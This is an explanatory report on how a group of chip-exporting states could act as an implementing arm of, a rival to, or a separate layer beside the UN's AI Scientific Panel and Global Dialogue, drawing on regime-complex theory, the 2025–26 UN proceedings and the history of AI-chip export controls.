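# How a group of chip-supplying states could relate to the UN's AI panel and dialogue

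## Chip suppliers, universal bodies and how institutions connect

The most capable AI systems run on specialised computer chips. A few states control the supply of those chips, or of the equipment, memory and software that chipmakers need, and several of them already require companies to get a licence to export these goods. If some of these states also coordinated who may buy them, they would form a chip-supplier group.

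In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, in which 193 states have one vote each, created two global bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity and assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a recurring meeting of governments and other participants. A chip-supplier group could withhold chips, which neither UN body can do, but it would represent perhaps half a dozen governments. The group might act on behalf of the UN bodies, compete with them, or do a different job alongside them.

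States have paired small groups with universal bodies before, in nuclear trade, chemicals, diamonds and climate. A universal body is an institution open to all states, such as the General Assembly or a treaty that nearly every state has joined. Political scientists have terms for such pairings, but these are easier to understand once the reader knows about the chips.

### From design to data centre

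An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used by neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. A neural network consists largely of tables of numbers, and training or running it mostly involves multiplying those tables together an enormous number of times. An AI chip does many thousands of calculations at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor. The best-known AI chips developed from graphics processors, which do much the same arithmetic for video games.

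For example, Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, designs its Blackwell line of chips with software mostly from other American firms. It owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms.

The foundry has to print that design onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. For the finest layers it needs an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Inside the machine, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin, which give off light of very short wavelength, and mirrors use that light to project the chip's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths allow finer lines, so more circuitry fits in the same space. Japanese firms supply much of the coating and a good part of the other equipment in the factory.

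Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for Blackwell. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 71% in the third quarter of 2025, as Blackwell entered peak mass production. The share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It has risen quickly, from 64.4% for the whole of 2024 to 69.9% for 2025, as Focus Taiwan reported. The next two foundries are far behind. Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to the Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. 蘇 adds that chips for AI servers kept TSMC's advanced production lines full.

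These shares count revenue from every sort of contract chip, phone processors included, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. They also belong to a company, and TSMC has plants in the United States and Japan as well as Taiwan. Still, the advanced end is where TSMC earns its money. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, reported that 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from processes of 7 nanometres and finer. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of the technology; smaller means newer.)

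A fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait. Manufacturers stack memory chips, run vertical wires through them, and place the stack beside the processor in the same package. South Korea dominates this step through SK Hynix and Samsung, and the other large supplier, Micron, is American. Server makers build the packages into racks for data centres, where tens of thousands of chips may work on a single model. The United States has more data-centre capacity of this kind than any other country.

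Every step has few suppliers for much the same reasons. Entry takes huge investment and years of accumulated know-how, and the leading firm earns the revenue that pays for the next generation. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly explicit about the bargaining power it gets from its technical lead and scale. Shortage adds to that power, because someone then has to decide which customers wait. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes record sales at the ten largest foundries partly to a continuing lack of advanced capacity for AI processors.

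The lead is not permanent. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But those were processors for laptops and phones, and releasing one early product is far from producing the volume that AI customers order.

For a supplier group, how the supply chain is structured matters more than any one market share. A usable processor needs a design, a factory and memory, so a state that is the only source of one step can block the whole product, as the Netherlands could with lithography machines. Where two states supply the same step, as South Korea and the United States do with memory, a buyer refused by one will go to the other, so the two have a reason to coordinate. Blocking also works slowly, because buyers can keep using the machines and chips they already own. China also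 has its own chipmaker, SMIC, which grew 20% in a single quarter of 2026, though largely on less advanced products.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no vote in the General Assembly, which created the Panel and the Dialogue. It has not been a UN member since 1971, when the Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, which claims the island as its own. Other institutions have found ways to include Taiwan, which joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". A chip-supplier group could seat Taiwan on whatever terms its members liked, but if the group then wanted a mandate from the General Assembly, Beijing would have a say in those terms.

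### Regimes and regime complexes

In political science, a regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept on a given issue. Scholars used to study regimes one at a time, as if each issue had its own. Seeds are a good example of why that approach stopped working.

For most of history, anyone could take cuttings or seed from another country, and nobody owned the genes inside. During the twentieth century, governments turned those genes into property, but never in a single negotiation. A 1961 convention gave breeders rights over new plant varieties. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hosted accords on crop genes, while an international network of research centres ran the gene banks. The WTO set minimum standards for patents, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity addressed who should share in the proceeds. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic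 Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor called this kind of arrangement a regime complex, which they defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

The agreements in a regime complex are "nonhierarchical", meaning that if a rule in one contradicts a rule in another, states have no agreed way to decide which prevails. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) treats this as the defining political feature of a regime complex. A court or legislature can usually settle such a conflict within a country, but between countries there are competing claims to supremacy. For instance, Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above other treaties, while the European Union's Court of Justice has insisted that EU law and human rights obligations come first.

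Article 103 would add little legal weight to the Panel or the Dialogue in any case. It gives priority to obligations under the Charter, but the General Assembly set up both bodies by resolution, and outside the UN's internal affairs, Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. A supplier state that ignored a Panel finding would therefore break no Charter obligation.

Several AI governance bodies already have partly overlapping remits, and Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, finds that together they resemble a regime complex. A chip-supplier group would add one more body.

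### Parallel, overlapping, nested

In a 1998 book, Vinod Aggarwal, a political scientist at Berkeley, developed a way to classify the links between institutions. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) uses a version with three types of link.

Parallel institutions have no formal or direct substantive overlap. A town's library and swimming pool, for example, serve the same people, but the rules of one don't apply to the other. Blavoukos and Bourantonis's *Nested Institutions* gives the international example of the WTO, which handles trade, and the International Monetary Fund, which handles monetary affairs.

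Institutions overlap when they have authority over the same issue and none is subordinate to another. European governments, for example, can answer to the EU, the WTO and the International Labour Organization at once.

When institutions are nested, the narrower one works within the framework of the wider one. A village football league, for example, sets its own fixtures and fines but plays by the national association's rules. The standard international example is the old agreement on trade in textiles, which governments negotiated within the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. GATT's norms limited the terms governments could agree on, but the textile agreement still let rich countries discriminate against poor ones.

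The labels vary a little between authors. Aggarwal (2005), in *The Dynamics of Trade Liberalization*, has four types because he divides the unconnected cases in two. "Horizontal" institutions divide related work between them, and "independent" ones govern fields that hardly interact. Blavoukos and Bourantonis say two bodies overlap if they have some member states in common. That test is not much help with the UN, which shares members with almost any group of states, so authority over the same issue is a more useful criterion.

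All of these types describe a pair of institutions. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, look at whole issue areas and arrange them along a line. At one end is a single integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules. At the other is a scatter of institutions with no core and hardly any links. Nested regimes lie toward the integrated end, because they have an identifiable core and something close to a hierarchy. Regime complexes, in Keohane and Victor's sense, are in the middle: the parts connect, but no overall design holds them together. Overlapping institutions belong there. Parallel institutions with nothing to link them belong toward the fragmented end. (Alter and Meunier use the term more broadly and count all three types as ingredients of regime complexity, so long as no hierarchy orders the whole.)

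Keohane and Victor expect one comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad issue, and a regime complex when their interests diverge. The United States wants to limit the advanced chips China can buy, while China wants to buy more. If Keohane and Victor are right, a single UN regime for chips is about the least likely outcome, and the realistic options involve several institutions.

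### Implementing arm, rival or separate layer

There are three relationships that a chip-supplier group could have with the UN bodies. Each resembles one of the types above, with some slippage.

As an implementing arm, the group would carry out a task that a universal body or its treaty had set or endorsed. For example, the governments in the Dialogue might agree that nobody should sell chips in bulk to buyers who refuse a certain safety standard, and the suppliers would then write that condition into their licences. This resembles nesting, but nested rules fit the wider framework from the start, whereas an endorsement can come after the rules are written. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members, wrote its own standards against terrorist financing, and the UN Security Council later urged every state to apply them. In a sense, the task force now implements a UN policy that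 it wrote itself.

A rival competes with the universal body for the same function, members or authority. Rivals always overlap, but many overlapping institutions are not rivals, or later stop being rivals. Alter and Raustiala cite work by Gehring and Faude, who argue that competition between overlapping institutions can end in a turf war or in a settled division of labour. Overlap is therefore weak evidence of rivalry, and one also has to know whether the two bodies are competing for the same function, members or authority.

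A separate layer performs a different function beside the universal body and has no formal link to it. The closest match is a parallel institution, or Aggarwal's horizontal kind if each side knows what the other is doing. The match is imperfect because two bodies with no formal link can still alter each other's work a good deal. Decisions about chip licences help determine which countries can train large models, which changes what the Panel has to assess and which governments come to the Dialogue with a grievance.

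### Does nesting change anything?

This sorting may not be very informative. Alter and Meunier, who set out the three types, doubt that the politics of nested regimes differ fundamentally from those of overlapping ones, mainly because there is no hierarchy between the institutions. If international law does not place the wider institution above the narrower one, a group "inside" a universal body can follow its own policy in a disagreement just as easily as a group outside it.

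Trade offers some support for this. Governments like to describe their bilateral trade deals as nested in the WTO, because Article 24 of GATT permits free-trade agreements that cover "substantially all trade". Aggarwal calls the claim "dubious at best", since many of the deals leave out whole sectors. Blavoukos and Bourantonis describe a more elaborate case, the EU's rules on banana imports. When the EU created its single market, it had to merge three different import systems while keeping its promises to former colonies, which had preferential access, and its GATT obligations to developing countries in general. The new system took four years to agree and then conflicted with WTO rules. Although most of these commitments were formally nested, the parties took the dispute to national courts, the European Court of Justice or the trade panels, depending on which looked most promising.

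The best evidence on the other side comes from the European currency crisis of 1992–93, when the European Monetary System, which tied currencies to one another, nearly collapsed. France and Germany rescued it even though they had other options, some perhaps better for them in the short run. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, following a study by Weber, attribute the rescue to clear nesting, because the currency system was part of European integration and its failure would have endangered the Maastricht Treaty. That explanation seems right but incomplete. The two governments rescued the system because both wanted the larger project. Chip suppliers so far have no comparable stake in the Panel or the Dialogue, and it isn't obvious what they would lose by defying either.

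Four older pairings put the doubt to a test:

- the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear goods, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Australia Group, which coordinates export rules for chemicals and biological materials, and the Chemical Weapons Convention
- the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, and the General Assembly
- the small climate clubs and the universal UN bodies on climate

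If nesting changes the politics, groups with a formal tie to a universal body should defer to that body more often than groups without one. If Alter and Meunier's suspicion is correct, the tie should make little difference when interests conflict.

### Choosing the forum, changing the rules

When several institutions have a claim on an issue, states can forum shop, which means choosing the institution most likely to give the outcome they want. Alter and Meunier mention a study by Judith Kelley of governments that shopped for the election monitors they expected to be most lenient. Raustiala and Victor expect forum shopping wherever separate forums exist, but they add that its extent depends on factors such as membership and barriers to entry. With chips, membership favours the supplier states, which could raise a matter in the group or in the Dialogue, whichever suited them. A state that cannot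 get chips has no seat in the group, so it has one fewer forum to choose from.

Regime shifting is more ambitious. A state works in one institution to change the rules in another. Developing countries did this after richer states outmanoeuvred them in the WTO over intellectual property. They encouraged bodies such as the World Health Organization to make statements about the balance between patents and public health, then cited those statements in the WTO when they negotiated exceptions. States short of chips could try something similar by getting a finding from the Panel or a statement from the Dialogue about access to computing power, then confronting the suppliers with it.

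Strong states shift regimes too. European governments avoided obligations under refugee law by setting up new forums on migration, where they made arrangements to keep potential refugees from reaching their territory. Alter and Meunier think that a crowded field of institutions sometimes helps the weak and sometimes the strong, while Daniel Drezner, in his conclusion to the same set of articles, suspects that the strong benefit more. There is reason to side with Drezner on chips. Keohane and Victor point out that bargaining power depends partly on how well a state does without an agreement, and the suppliers would still have the chips if talks at the UN failed.

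### Four questions

Four questions offer a better way to tell which of the three relationships holds, because a group's name, or a friendly reference to it in a UN resolution, is a poor guide. The questions apply equally to nuclear exporters, diamond traders and chipmaking states.

1. **Who authorised the group?** A mandate that a treaty or a universal body gave in advance points to an implementing arm. Governments that simply met and agreed among themselves may have founded a rival or a separate layer. Later endorsement falls somewhere in between, as with the Financial Action Task Force.
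2. **Who writes its control list or rules?** A control list is the list of items for which members of a supplier group require an export licence. If the members alone write it, they decide what the group does, whatever mandate they hold.
3. **How are non-members heard?** They may have a vote, a right to consultation, an occasional briefing or nothing. The less they have, the more reason they have to take their case to the universal body and try to shift the rules from there.
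4. **What happens when the group and the universal body disagree?** This is the question that bears most directly on Alter and Meunier's doubt, because a hierarchy has no visible effect while everyone agrees. If the group's members change course, the universal body has some real authority over them. If they carry on as before, the nesting was only on paper.

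## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), largely determines whether a chip-supplier group could become an implementing arm of the UN's two AI bodies. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025. Most of its twelve paragraphs deal with appointments, chairs and meeting places, but a few concern things that chip suppliers control.

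### What the Assembly set up

The main restriction is in the preamble, where the Assembly limited both bodies to "the non-military domain". Governments that restrict chip exports usually give military use as one of their main reasons, so neither body may take up what is often the suppliers' strongest argument. The Panel could study how a chip shortage affects hospitals or universities, but not whether a particular buyer's chips will be used by an army. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) applied the limit quite strictly, leaving out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. A supplier group that wanted the Panel's help would have to give civilian reasons for its controls, such as the safety of the models that buyers train.

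The Assembly asks the Panel in paragraph 1 for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The Panel reviews existing research and does not run its own investigations. It could report that three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, or that export controls have slowed AI development in some country by a given amount, but it could not advise anyone to loosen or tighten the controls. The Panel may also issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, and it may consult outside experts informally. This gives suppliers a limited way to contribute. Their engineers and licensing officials know more about who has which chips than most academics do, and the Panel could draw on that knowledge for a brief without asking governments for permission.

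The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics in paragraph 4. The closest to chips is to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries". High-performance computing uses many processors together on one problem, which for AI means large clusters of the chips that suppliers license. The Assembly wrote this clause as a promise of help to countries that lack computing power, so a scheme to reserve chips for public research centres in poorer countries would fit the topic, but a list of banned buyers would not. Two other topics, the safety of AI systems and the compatibility of different governance approaches, are broad enough to cover shared safety conditions on chip sales.

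The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside another UN conference. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for governments to negotiate or vote on the summary.

In paragraph 8, the Assembly tells the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations in which governments are to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result feeds into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members first committed to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide at that review whether the terms of both bodies continue.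 If suppliers wanted a UN text to mention their group, the consultations and the review would be the two obvious openings.

The Assembly provided no new money, so the Secretary-General must staff both bodies "within existing resources". States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are public. With such limited funding, the Assembly was clearly not planning an agency with inspectors.

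### Powers the two bodies lack

Neither body can make rules, inspect anything, issue licences or delegate work to others. If every government at the 2027 meeting agreed that large orders of AI chips should go only to data centres with certain safeguards, the co-chairs could record that agreement. But the Dialogue has no committee to define the safeguards, no inspectors to visit data centres, and no procedure for putting the supplier states in charge of enforcement, so each supplier would apply its own law.

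In paragraph 9, which comes closest to delegation, the Assembly encourages UN agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity. This instruction is weak even for the agencies, and it does not cover groups outside the UN.

The Assembly could fill the gap by passing a new resolution that asks supplier states to attach some condition to their exports and report back each year. The resolution would only be a recommendation, but a supplier group could cite it when asked who authorised the group. Until the Assembly does this, any chip-supplier group would be acting only on its members' own authority.

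### The vote on the Panel's members

The consensus of August 2025 did not last. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. (The other 72 members are missing from the count.)

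The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century.

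The complaint about regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which does not allow the panel even to recommend policy, let alone regulate. The same US administration had also let the resolution pass without a vote less than six months earlier. The point about competition is more serious. Chips are among the main US advantages in that competition, so the United States is unlikely to want them under any UN mandate.

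Eight days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes a US policy of opposing AI frameworks from international bodies but supporting joint work among like-minded nations. A chip-supplier group would fit that policy well if it limited its ties to the UN.

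Other suppliers welcomed the Panel. Cyprus spoke on behalf of the EU, which includes the Netherlands, and South Korea joined the statement. A group made up of these suppliers and the United States would therefore include the Panel's main opponent and some of its supporters. They would have to resolve their disagreement before the group could ask the UN for anything.

The countries more likely to ask for chips spoke mainly about inclusion. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. It regretted the call for a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance. China separately urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

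The panel includes two experts each from the United States and China and one each from Japan and South Korea, but they do not represent their governments. It has none from the Netherlands or Taiwan, although both are part of the chip supply chain.

### The preliminary report on chips and computing power

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, under the co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its figures for 2025 show how unevenly countries share computing power and model development:

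| Location | Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 |
| China | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 |

China produced about a third of the notable models with 15% of the known computing power. Chinese developers' efficient use of chips may explain part of the gap, but some of it probably comes from how computing power is measured. The measure covers only clusters that researchers know about, and a company that worries about export controls has good reason not to disclose its clusters. It also assigns each cluster to the country where it is located, regardless of who rents it. A supplier group that wanted to limit what a country can do with AI would need to know who uses the chips, which these figures don't show.

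The Panel names three steps in the supply chain at which one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, TSMC in leading-edge chip production (its share of all contract chipmaking is lower) and Nvidia in the design of AI chips. It puts the combined share of the three largest suppliers at more than 60% in each of three other markets: high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and access to AI models through programming interfaces.

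The Panel says little about what suppliers may do with this position. In a passage on the public interest, it argues that better global access to computing would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and open new markets for suppliers. A government that had lost access to chips could quote that line in the Dialogue. The suppliers could respond by quoting the same passage, where the Panel also expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models.

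It does not assess export controls. It lists the supply chain, including chip manufacturing, among the subjects on which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. Its examples of future briefs are on other subjects, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, although the Panel could choose to cover export controls in the last of these.

Governments could also directly ask the Panel to study chips, since it writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This would be the least demanding way for a supplier group to link to the UN, because it would involve no mandate and no obligations. But the Panel might conclude that the controls do a lot of harm to third countries and little for safety, and the suppliers could not withdraw the finding.

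In a Geneva session a few days later, which the United Nations transcribed, one speaker argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because whoever has the most computing power also has more influence over which risks researchers measure and which tests they accept. If that is right, the Panel's dependence on existing research is itself a problem, because much of the evidence about frontier AI comes from the countries and companies that already have the chips.

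### The Geneva meeting

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. Two other sources give higher figures. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, while *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says all 193 UN members took part. The UN ran the meeting, so its count is probably the best, and even 163 is far more governments than any supplier group would have.

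The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Germany, by comparison, sent its federal minister for digital affairs. The American presence was modest, but it shows that a state can vote against the Panel and still attend the Dialogue.

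UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at the opening for a global system of AI governance and guaranteed access for developing countries. Guaranteed access would at some point involve chips. The consultations before the meeting suggest that many governments would agree with him. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A supplier group that brought only safety conditions to the Dialogue would be addressing a concern that most governments there had ranked below capacity-building.

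The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" recorded in the Co-Chairs' Summary. Two have little to do with chips. One is that AI holds promise for development as long as countries weigh its risks, and the other is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.

The second area comes much closer. The co-chairs list computing power among the divides that decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and they call "access to relevant technologies and resources" essential, along with investment and cooperation. They do not say who should provide the access or on what terms. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also notes calls in the summary for greater investment in computing power. A state that wants to press the suppliers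 could use this language, but the summary is the co-chairs' account of a discussion, and no government has signed it.

In the fourth area, the co-chairs conclude that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and they describe the UN as a "distinctive convening platform". They ask for greater coherence among existing initiatives but do not propose to put the UN in charge of any of them.

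The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassador of South Korea. They will also hold the consultations on common understandings, so a diplomat from one of the main chip-supplying states will help steer the only part of the process meant to produce an agreement among governments. Co-chairs usually try to act neutrally, so Cha's role does not guarantee a text that favours suppliers, but South Korea will know early what other governments want.

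The Dialogue's future after May is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 discussion said the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate to convene only once more. The resolution is more ambiguous. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue annually, but fixed the venue for the first two meetings and left itself free to reconsider at the review.

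### Disputes over the Panel's independence

A supplier group would gain little from evidence distrusted by other governments. People have disputed the Panel's independence since before it was created, and those who raise the issue do not all worry about the same threat.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls the arguments over governments' role in the Panel. The developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for giving the Panel administrative guidance and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence the Panel's work. Governments help define the questions for the UN's climate science panel and approve its summaries. The General Assembly gave them no such role on the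 AI Panel, so a supplier government has no formal way to soften a finding about chips before the Panel publishes it.

Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that technology companies should not influence the Panel. Yet Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms, and he doubts that the safeguards will hold. How much this matters probably depends on the subject. The other 36 members could easily outweigh these four in a brief on AI and the environment, but the four would be among the few with inside knowledge of chip supply, and large American technology firms are among the biggest buyers of AI chips.

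Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian expert. Its representative said the expert has close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel's report leaves open what the Panel means by independence, how it secures it and how anyone could check. This is partly because the Assembly's resolution did not specify how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure. Oweke attributes this omission to governments' failure to agree on detailed principles. At the February meeting, the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree among themselves on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

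The Panel replies in its preliminary report that its members serve in their personal capacity and that it "exercised full discretion" over the content. It adds that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that they described the document as a common baseline for governments everywhere.

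These replies explain how the Panel wants to work, but Tucker and colleagues were asking for a way to verify it. The resolution helps somewhat by requiring candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment. It also allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. But the Assembly required only donations to be made public, not the disclosures. If the Panel ever took up chip supply, it could answer much of the criticism by publishing members' links to chip designers, chip buyers and licensing authorities along with the brief.

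### Coordinating other institutions

The organisers titled the final discussion in Geneva "Dialogue of Dialogues". The idea is that the UN should connect existing AI initiatives and leave each to run itself. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports this approach. Small coalitions would go ahead on a problem they share, and the UN would help them make their rules compatible so that other countries could adopt them. Costa Rica suggested a modest target for 2027: common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that countries can exchange.

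In Chatham House's view, the approach cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with the US-led Pax Silica or the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. It would work best among countries outside that rivalry. Chatham House also compares it to the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization, which seems too generous because the Dialogue lacks their powers to set rules. The aviation body adopts technical standards that governments must either follow or formally depart from, and the health body can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out.

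One kind of coalition that Chatham House recommends is the "compute coalition", in which countries pool computing resources and expertise so that they depend less on the AI superpowers. Its examples include the EU's AI Continent Action Plan and a Brazilian plan that supports joint research with Latin American and African partners. The Panel also thinks that some countries may have to pool computing power, capital and talent to develop AI at all. Such coalitions would still have to buy most of their chips from the same few suppliers, but a supplier group would find it harder to ignore one large joint customer than thirty small ones. The Dialogue would be a natural place for the two sides to meet.

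In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue that the UN must lead on global AI governance, and they propose an agenda for an "action-orientated" Dialogue. The best reason for UN leadership is that countries outside the small groups are represented there. But the paper was published in January 2026, a month before the United States voted against the Panel. To lead on chips, the UN would need either the main suppliers' consent or some power over them, and at present it has neither. Coordination requires less, so it is the more realistic role for the next few years.

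The role is still not an easy one. One panellist in Geneva pointed to internet governance, where useful institutions grew up outside the UN and the UN found ways to work alongside them, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. At the same session, a UNESCO official presented figures showing that only 87 of 623 AI initiatives across the UN system involved more than one UN body. Those bodies have a Secretary-General who calls for unity, and they often have the same donors. A chip-supplier group would have its own members, its own licensing laws and no need of UN money, so the UN would have to offer it something it wanted, perhaps the Panel's evidence or wider acceptance of the group's rules.

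## Export controls on AI chips

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each decide under their own law who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. They consult one another, but no treaty binds them to a common policy and no universal body has given them a task. These states are the closest thing so far to a chip-supplier group, and their controls give some idea of how suppliers behave when no higher authority oversees them.

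### How a control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of export-controlled items and gives each kind a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. A company must get a licence before sending a listed item to certain countries.

The list has to describe chips without relying on brand names, which companies can change overnight. BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

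TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is much the same whichever speed the maker quotes. Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Small, dense chips can need one from a TPP of 1,600, because a buyer could otherwise link many of them together.

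Officials can still approve the export of a chip that requires a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

The applicant must also name the buyer and the intended use, which officials check against lists of prohibited users and uses. Officials can later visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be, although visits in China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

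The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad. Without it, the controls would achieve little, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful chip and orders it from TSMC. The factory uses American equipment, and the designers probably used American software. If the chip exceeds the threshold, US law treats it as a product of American technology, and TSMC needs a US licence to send it to China. The United States can therefore block the shipment even though the chip was made in Taiwan. This power lasts only while factories cannot do without American tools, and other suppliers resent it.

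### From October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and some of the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits, and BIS changed the limits a year later. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the 2023 rule also required exporters to notify the government before they sold certain chips just below the threshold. The licence requirement now also covered exports to Chinese firms' subsidiaries in other countries.

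The American rules left ASML and Japanese toolmakers free to sell machines that American companies could not. The Dutch government had already withheld permission to send extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 it also restricted the more advanced immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. This light has a longer wavelength, and the machines put a film of water above the wafer to sharpen the image. With repeated exposures, a factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips, at greater cost. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its own export control list the same year. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* attributes the Dutch restrictions to US pressure.

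Since then, American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights (the learned numbers) of some AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. By then it had also stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, but it allowed them again in the summer. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, but in November it suspended the change for a year, according to Mondaq's *Current state of US export controls* (2025).

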